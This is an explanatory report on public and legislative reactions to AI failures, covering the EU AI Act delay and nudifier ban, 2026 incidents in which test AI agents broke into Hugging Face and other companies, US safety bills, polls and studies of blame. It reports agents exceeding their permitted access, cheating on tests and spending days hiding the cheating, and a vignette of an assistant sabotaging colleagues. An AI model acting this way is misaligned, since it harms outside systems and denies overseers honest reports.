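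Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the Digital Services Act against X. The slow progress of the case against X supports this criticism. However, the Act deals with platforms, and many nudification services are small websites. The Commission's letter also suggests that no existing EU law clearly prohibited the systems themselves.

### Did the ban provide cover for the delay?

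The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, testing for bias and providing for human oversight. For systems used in areas such as policing, education, hiring and public benefits, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The first group includes systems like the Dutch benefits office's risk model, which is no longer in use.

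On a favourable reading, legislators filled a gap with a precise rule and gave companies time to prepare for duties that nobody could yet explain to them. A more suspicious reading is that the ban's popularity made it easier to pass the unpopular delay. The Greens opposed parts of the package that loosened the rules for industrial AI, and civil society groups had attacked the Commission's plans as deregulation since November 2025.

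The dates rule out the strongest version of the second reading. The Commission proposed the delay before the scandal and already gave December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Governments added the ban only at the end of their own negotiations, when they had largely agreed on the rest. No one hid the delay either. Parliament's March press release was titled *Artificial Intelligence Act: delayed application, ban on nudifier apps*.

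If anything, the delay helped the ban. The high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 unless the omnibus passed first, so supporters of the omnibus had to avoid a long dispute. That made the threat from France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia serious.

The ban may still have given members of Parliament who disliked the delay a reason to vote for the package, or at least to abstain. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on it, stressed both "extending certain timelines" and the "outright ban" when it passed. But the 423 votes in favour don't show how many members would have opposed a delay on its own, and no separate vote on the final package tested this.

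Parliament and governments also made the delay firmer than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's plan could have let the duties start earlier if the standards were ready, but the final law fixed the dates, which Parliament said would give companies certainty. A high-risk system already on the market by the new date is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually. Some systems launched during the extra months may therefore never have to meet the duties.

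## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the September alarm

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests. The known damage was small. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agents accessed several credentials and some internal data, but that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models it hosts.

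The break-in made headlines in July, but alarm peaked seven weeks later, when a researcher left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of acting irresponsibly. Members of Congress then promoted a series of AI safety bills, none of which had become law by early December.

### The dispute over "rogue"

Many headlines reported that OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it had not. He said OpenAI gave the agent a task and the agent cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word in a limited sense. He thought the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, because breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. He did not suggest that it had developed malicious goals.

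Both men spoke within about a day of OpenAI's announcement. More details came out on 30 September, when Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, which makes Woodward's description look too mild. But a system that cheats to get a good score has a reason to hide the cheating, so concealment alone doesn't show that the agents had aims of their own.

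Anthropic examined four break-ins by its Claude models in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It called the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems they were entering were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

The word "rogue" can also make OpenAI sound like a bystander, though several experts thought the company had been careless. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said the test did not seem well contained or well monitored. Blame can also be hard to assign under criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

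### From the first disclosure to the alarm

The main events up to mid-September were:

- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agent was behind an attack that Hugging Face had reported the week before. It called the incident "unprecedented", as Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported.
- Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed its four incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three.
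- On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.
- On 9 September, OpenAI said it was pressing for mandatory national safety requirements.
- On 14 September, shares in AI companies fell worldwide after several heads of AI companies called for slower development. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".
- On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate demanding binding safety standards.
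- On 17 September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.

Coxon had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he gave up his job to criticize them publicly. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct" and that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than one in ten, though he considered current models low-risk. His agreement was harder to dismiss as a grudge because he still worked at Anthropic.

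Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader political reaction than the one that followed earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them, including some who had seldom taken a strong position on AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, discussed "catastrophic risks" on the talk show *The View*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session of the House.

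Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote an essay calling for slower progress and urging every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, though Altman later explained that he meant slowing down, not stopping.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to Trump, was sceptical of these appeals. He told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to stop acting as if they needed permission. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the firms already in the lead. His suspicion is reasonable, but his remedy is weaker than it sounds, because a company that slows down alone can lose its place to a competitor.

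### What set off the alarm?

The July break-in was not enough by itself to cause ignition, the point at which a failure noticed mainly by specialists begins to anger the broad public. OpenAI had admitted responsibility, national newspapers had covered the story, and the essential facts were available by 22 July, but the rush of statements from Congress came in the second week of September. Reuters did ask the Senate majority leader, John Thune, about AI legislation in late July, and he replied that he had been working on a bill "for quite a while".

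In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI and the difficulty of speaking out. The press covered it widely, but Congress did not respond as it did in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, testified at the Senate hearing two years later.

The two together are therefore the most likely cause. The break-ins gave Coxon's warning a recent example that people could picture, and Coxon blamed the companies for a danger that the word "rogue" had made seem like a machine's fault. People who wanted new laws cited both. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, published the letter in which the 20 organisations argued that the incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts, "taken together", demanded a strong response. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol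 Hill*, quotes a letter in which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relied on the break-ins, writing that swarms of rogue agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do.

But other changes might each have made the reaction larger too. Hubinger had confirmed the warning from inside the company, new break-ins were still coming to light that week, the chief executives soon added their own appeals, and an election was eight weeks away. There seems to be no published count of news stories or web searches that covers both July and September, and Reuters was describing what lawmakers said, not measuring the reaction. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described "simmering worries" that had reached a boil by 12 September, which suggests that concern had been building before Coxon resigned. If so, another disclosure might have set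 off a similar reaction without him.

### What Americans told pollsters

Many Americans already feared AI. In a survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. The table compares that survey with polls from autumn 2026, two of which Hashim and colleagues cite. In November, Our World in Data published a comparison of surveys that included the September Quinnipiac poll.

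| Date | Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 16 September 2026 (published) | Politico | How great is the risk that AI "will destroy humanity"? | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | A poll cited by Hashim and colleagues | Should the US slow AI development to make it safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us"? | 60% yes |
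| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| 8 October 2026 (published) | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The questions in the table are close paraphrases except where they are in quotation marks. The figures do not show whether the September alarm changed people's minds, because the polls behind the rise from 53% to 63% asked different questions. The first asked whether destruction was likely, and the second asked whether there was a moderate risk of it. Somebody who put the chance at one in ten could answer no to the first and yes to the second. The question about China is more informative because it includes the main drawback of slowing down, and most people still chose to slow down.

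People also believed AI companies' warnings more than they trusted the companies. In the poll that asked about China, 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% wanted the United States to set safety guardrails. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, so the 91% is not evidence of support for any particular bill.

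The fear also did not make AI a leading election issue. The pollster David Shor found in September that AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, about level with crime. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), said after the November election that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide. Both may be right, since candidates can argue about a subject that few people base their vote on.

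### Which bills existed before July

Several of the bills that politicians promoted in September predated the break-ins. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) lists many of the bills then under discussion. "Frontier" in their titles refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time.

| Proposal | Origin | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Thune and Klobuchar's draft | A 2023 bill that passed committee in 2024, with a new version under way by July 2026 | Companies must show that they take reasonable precautions |
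| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | September 2025 | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Obernolte and Trahan's bill, later called the Frontier Act | Draft released by early June 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans, and states may not regulate AI development for three years |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Before Coxon's resignation | Powerful models need a "kill switch", and the government can order a shutdown |
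| Kennedy's bill | September 2026 | A kill switch that companies control |
| Hawley's liability bill | Announced on 29 September 2026 | Companies are liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment |

The alarm thus drew new attention to existing bills before it produced many new ones. This roughly fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, though ready proposals and public concern were not enough. The existing bills also addressed concerns that predated the break-ins. The Obernolte and Trahan draft covered workforce training and international standards as well as frontier models, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that it would also have renewed a law on sharing information about cyber threats. Hawley's liability plan responded more directly to the break-ins. It would also have made clear that criminal penalties for hacking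 apply to a company or user who deploys an agent to commit a crime.

### How the Senate talks stalled

The AI safety bill with the best chance of becoming law in 2026 was the draft by Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which Cruz was also negotiating. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week.

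Four days later Rozen (2026) described its contents in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, citing an aide and a lobbyist. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The senators were also discussing a role for the federal courts if the government wanted to block the release of an unsafe model. It was undecided how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

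By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text.

#### Preemption

The Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Overriding state laws with a national one, known as preemption, appeals to companies that would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But it means that a weak federal law can be worse for safety than no federal law. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

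Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported her objections a day after writing about the bill's momentum. The 20 organisations asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. In the House, overriding state laws made the Obernolte and Trahan bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, though it had also helped bring a Republican and a Democrat together.

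#### The election calendar

The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, until after the 3 November election. Some Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act.

Most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned to avoid a long debate by asking for unanimous consent to his kill switch bill on 16 September, but any one senator can block such a request. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he called a broader AI bill "impossible" before the election and probably also in the short session after it. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026)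 had reported that senators did not expect Kennedy's, Hawley's or Sanders's bill to advance. Sanders also arranged a private briefing that day for senators of both parties, where the speakers included Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

#### The White House

Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, which Rozen took as an indication that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. His point about a moratorium was a serious objection to Sanders's plan, but few of the bills under discussion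 proposed one, and the objection did not apply to proposals for testing or audits.

Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he also wanted industry to lead. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, said the country had to slow AI development. But these were mostly statements by individuals, and several senators said their party did not discuss AI regulation in detail at its policy lunch on 15 September.

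### The accord, the hearing and the task force

Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, the day the Senate stalemate became public. The executives signed a commitment to certain safety values, which Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes the commitment's statement that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The document also set out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, said the next day that voluntary promises would not be enough.

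Kim was speaking at a hearing Hawley chaired on the break-ins. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists its subject as protecting the country against attacks by AI agents. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had met members of both parties dozens of times in recent weeks. Hawley considers an agent a product and thinks its maker should pay if the maker builds it recklessly and it shuts down a hospital or a bank.

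Ohm thought that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might cover such cases. But he expected years of confusing court decisions and asked Congress for strict liability, under which a company pays for serious harm even if it was careful. A California court may soon test the existing law. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's computer-access law. The group asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

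Hobbhahn told the senators that the incidents were "our warning shots", meaning limited failures that warn of a larger danger. People disagree about whether it is wise to base policy on such events. Much of the discussion concerned China. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents run loose. The two senators were partly answering different questions, because China could restrain its agents and still try to build more capable models.

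On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has gone further than Trump's September posts suggested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approving advanced models before release. Trump was therefore less opposed to government control of AI than to new legislation imposing it. An informal system can act quickly, but a president can end it as easily, and the public has no statute to check it against.

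Trump's language also softened a little. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

#### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress, and they had expected more from a company that had called for a slowdown. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove about a danger that nobody has seen yet. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported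 that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The leak gave some support to Sacks's suspicion, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's warnings were insincere. A company can fear its own technology and still prefer a law that places little burden on it.

### The position in December

Democrats won the November elections and are due to control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They were already turning their attention to AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all stricter than what senators had discussed in September. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

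Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing under both bills.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally and again before they are released. The regulator could limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders.

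OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released one of the models involved. A licence for release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, and more testing would not have helped unless the tests were better contained. The SAFE draft's liability rule and its evaluators inside companies are better suited to this kind of failure. But most of the draft would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

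None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That removes the objection that helped stall the autumn talks, but may give Republicans less reason to vote for the bills. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original Frontier Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version, although they are still talking. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

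#### The states

The main state laws on frontier AI also predate the break-ins. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed and modest ones close to industry practice had passed. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. New York followed with its own law that December. Illinois legislators passed a bill shortly before the June draft in Congress, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

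California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Hugging Face break-in may not count as one. The law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The concealment Painter described might qualify. At the Senate hearing, Kim worried that many incidents never become public, and a definition this narrow would leave some of them unreported. New York's law, which also requires companies to report incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027, just before the new Congress is due to meet.

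## Which failures set off a lasting reaction

The table compares the seven cases, using the MMR scare for vaccines and the Cruise crash for driverless cars. Time to ignition is the time from the failure, or the first public claim of one, to broad public anger. Duration is the time from that point until the reaction faded, or until December 2026 if it has not faded.

| | MMR vaccine | GM food in Europe | Cruise crash | Dutch benefits | Companion chatbots | Grok images | AI break-ins |
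|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Yes, though MMR was not the cause | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, many | A company |
| Children harmed | Feared, not confirmed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concealment | Alleged | Food had no labels | Yes | Yes | Not central | No | By the agents |
| A company to blame | Partly | Monsanto | Cruise | No, the state | Character.AI, OpenAI | xAI | OpenAI and others |
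| Prior distrust | Some | High after BSE | High in the city | Mostly of the parents | Of social media firms | Of X | High |
| Visible benefit | Low, as measles was rare | None for shoppers | For passengers | None for the parents | Yes | For few people | Yes, from AI generally |
| Organised campaigners | Yes | Yes | City officials, residents | A lawyer, two MPs | Parents, children's groups | Victims, legislators | Safety groups |
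| Ready remedy | Separate injections | Labels | Suspending permits | A hardship clause | Draft bills | An unused law, a pending bill | Rival bills |
| Time to ignition | 3 years | 2 years | 3 weeks | 8 years | 8 months | Days | 7 weeks |
| Duration | Over 20 years | About 20 years | About 1 year | 8 years so far | 2 years so far | 11 months so far | 3 months so far |

Several entries are judgement calls. Prior distrust is the least certain, because pollsters had seldom asked about it before each failure. The dates when outrage began are also approximate.

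### Comparisons with failures that faded

All seven cases drew a lasting reaction, so they need to be compared with failures that did not. Three similar failures caused much less anger: Cutter's polio vaccine in 1955, StarLink maize in the United States in 2000, and the Uber crash in Tempe in 2018.

Having a company to blame does not distinguish the failures that set off a lasting reaction from those that didn't. Cutter, Aventis and Uber were all easy to blame, while the culprit in the Dutch scandal was the state. The amount of harm doesn't distinguish them either. Cutter's vaccine killed at least ten people, whereas nobody has confirmed an injury from GM food, and the AI break-ins did little known damage.

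A named victim is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting reaction. Newspapers around the world reported Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, but Arizona hardly changed its rules. Harm to children is also a weaker predictor than one might expect. The death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta drew no wide attention for almost two years. Harm to children seems to matter more once a bill reaches a vote, because few politicians want to vote against protecting children. The California Senate passed Adam's Law unanimously and the US House passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, while the bills on frontier AI stalled.

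The failures differed most clearly in what the people responsible did next. Cutter and the food companies that had used StarLink quickly recalled their products, and Uber stopped its road tests. Where the reaction lasted, the public had some reason to think that people in charge knew about a problem and either hid it or carried on. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging. Dutch officials ignored their own legal adviser and later gave parents blacked-out files. X responded to complaints about Grok by limiting the feature to paying customers, and the Raines alleged that OpenAI's software had repeatedly flagged their son's messages. Jacob Coxon accused two companies of building something their own staff thought could kill everyone.

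This is broader than concealment, and the belief can be mistaken, as it was with MMR. The pattern fits Peter Sandman's view that trust and responsiveness matter more than dread. But causation may partly run the other way, because reporters and lawyers look hardest for damaging documents once a story is already big. Investigators also found many problems with Uber's safety culture, but they published them a year and a half after the crash. If an insider had leaked them in the first week, the reaction in Tempe might have been more like the one in San Francisco.

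Distrust and visible benefit help explain why people reacted differently to the polio and MMR vaccines. American parents in 1955 knew polio well and seldom blamed the government. British parents in 1998 rarely saw measles, and ministers had recently been wrong about the safety of beef. Chatbots are popular but still provoke anger, so a visible benefit does not prevent outrage, though it may affect what people ask for. Californian legislators limited children's use of chatbots, while British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products.

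Campaigners were active in all seven cases, but also in the StarLink affair, so a campaign may be necessary without being enough.

A ready remedy can shorten a public reaction or turn it into law. People may lose interest if a company can apply the remedy at once, as they did when Twitter gave up its cropping algorithm. When only legislators can apply it, a drafted law lets them act while people are still angry. Britain, for example, already had an unused offence when the Grok scandal began. Congress, by contrast, had several rival bills after the break-ins and passed none of them.

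The visibility of the harm, rather than any of the factors above, probably explains why a lasting reaction took days to start in the Grok case and eight years in the Dutch one. Grok posted its pictures in public, and anyone could repeat the request, whereas the Dutch parents' losses were recorded in thousands of separate letters. Shaffer Shane, who drew a similar idea from the Twitter case, adds that a reaction is more likely if the evidence makes the algorithm look like the only cause, since the real cause is usually a mixture of software and people. He offers these ideas as hypotheses, and nobody seems to have tested them on a larger set of failures.

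### Less anger at the machine, more doubt about the technology

Psychologists have studied blame by giving groups of participants vignettes, short invented stories that differ between groups in a detail or two. In these studies, people are often less angry at a machine than at a person who does the same thing, but they are quicker to hold one machine's failure against other machines than one person's failure against other people.

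Bigman and colleagues (2023) told some participants that a person had made hiring decisions that discriminated against women, and told others that an algorithm had. Across several samples, including one of technology workers, people felt less outrage at the algorithm's discrimination and were less likely to hold the company responsible. The main reason was that they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced.

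*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Stuart and Kneer, in which 513 people read about a person, a corporation or an AI system whose decision put others at risk. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI least. Stuart and Kneer think people faced with a bad outcome look for a human to hold responsible.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 participants across three studies how much they blamed an AI system, its developers and its users for a harmful decision. Giving a simple explanation for the decision made no difference. But when the explanation showed that the system had discriminated, for example by race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the system more. Blame for developers depended mainly on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame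 for users depended more on how harmful it was.

Neither unfairness nor harm had much effect on how much participants blamed the machine. Their blame depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. The evidence that this belief affected blame is weaker, because Lima and colleagues tried and failed to change how autonomous the system seemed and relied on participants' written reasons instead.

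Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about car crashes where the victim either survived or died. Participants consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially when the crash was severe.

Hong's result conflicts with the others less than it seems to. Discrimination offends people largely because of its motive, and they doubt that a machine has one. A crash is usually a failure of competence, and people may expect more competence from a machine than from a driver. Participants who blamed "the car" may also have been thinking of its maker. Institutions don't necessarily follow such ratings. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

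#### From one machine to all machines

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 vignette experiments about mistakes in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants. An AI system's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AI systems used for similar tasks more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

Manoli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in moral judgements, known as moral spillover, in which blame for one agent's act spreads to others seen as the same kind. In their first experiment, 720 American participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them scolded. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how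 likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind, were to act immorally.

| Whom participants rated | After the ordinary act | After the harmful act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | +2.63 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |

The harmful act damaged the reputation of both groups. The damage to chatbots was somewhat greater, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. (Manoli and colleagues write that the rating of the individual rose more for the chatbot than for the person, but the averages they report show the opposite.)

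The second experiment had 684 participants and used the same story. This time the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct made participants think worse of all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not of all humans when Ezal was a person. Participants still judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike.

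This is the clearest evidence of a double standard, but it has a simpler partial explanation. Everyone is human and has met thousands of other humans, so a story about one bad human assistant can hardly change anyone's view of humanity. Most people know far less about AIs. A fairer comparison might be with another unfamiliar group of people, such as the staff of a foreign company. The second experiment also changed several things at once, including the name, the size of the groups and the number of groups each person rated, so it cannot show which mattered.

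People can be less angry at a machine than at a person and still think worse of the whole technology. Their anger depends on whether someone meant harm or was culpably careless, and they doubt that a machine can do either. But they judge the technology by what they expect the next machine to do. They can put a clerk's cruel decision down to that clerk's character, but when software makes the same decision, they may reasonably suspect that every copy will do the same.

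That suspicion is sometimes right, as when all of Cruise's cars needed the same software change. But Waymo's cars ran different software, and a crowd in San Francisco still burned one a few months after the Cruise crash.

The experiments may also explain the order of events in some of the cases. An AI failure may at first cause more unease than anger, and anger may then grow when somebody identifies the people responsible. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since Congress reacted most strongly after Coxon had blamed the companies. However, the participants read a few paragraphs about strangers and gave their ratings within minutes, without hearing from campaigners or talking to friends. The experiments therefore cannot show whether their anger would have lasted.

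### What the incident databases add

Incident records describe real failures rather than the invented ones in vignettes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had started to tag official responses from the organisations involved, but only 48 incidents had any tagged reports. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official and proactive statements by a developer or deployer. Most of the others recorded what victims, legislators or other people had done, or gave a company's reply to a journalist.

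Incidents were more likely to draw a response when there was no known developer or deployer to blame. Such incidents made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses. About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and deployed the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with responses.

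One of the strongest reactions came in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023, after fake nude images of female pupils circulated at a high school. The police recovered no images, and nobody had identified the maker of the software used to create them. Parents organised, a 14-year-old pupil lobbied in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues think people reacted so strongly partly because the victims had no legal recourse.

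This is further evidence that people can be outraged without a company to blame. They may still need a person who did wrong on purpose, as anyone who makes a fake nude of a classmate does. The percentages are less certain because the counts are small (29% of 48 incidents is only 14). The editors also began tagging in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common, and they may have been more inclined to tag other people's reactions when there was no company to quote.

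The database included 41 typical Tesla crashes. In crashes involving automated driving, people often blame the human operator. But when Teslas hit parked fire engines and police cars, reporters were more likely to blame Tesla. One reporter pointed out that Teslas on Autopilot had now hit parked emergency vehicles three times. A repeated failure is hard to blame on one careless driver. San Francisco's firefighters also counted incidents to make their case against robotaxis.

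*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of 9,705 entries from three databases. The researchers had a language model process one news article for each entry and list any actions that people or organisations had taken in response. It found none in 29% of the articles. Of the 6,893 entries the researchers then classified, 33.5% to 44.6%, depending on the database, mentioned action by courts, police, regulators or legislators. In about a fifth to a quarter, companies or others restricted the system or its use. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in only 3.3% to 4.4%.

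The two studies report very different figures because they counted different things. Richards and colleagues relied on the editors' tags in the AI Incident Database, which were meant for official statements, and found tagged responses to 5% of incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues counted any reported reaction, including an apology, an investigation or a lawsuit, and found one in 95% of the database's entries.

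Neither figure measures public anger. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article per entry, usually the first, so they could not see whether a reaction lasted. Failures often get into the news only because someone sued, which inflates the share of legal action. Denial is probably undercounted, because a company that stays silent rarely produces a story. The number of articles about an incident doesn't measure attention well either. One regular contributor to the AI Incident Database told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding articles when the coverage contained nothing new or when they ran out of time.

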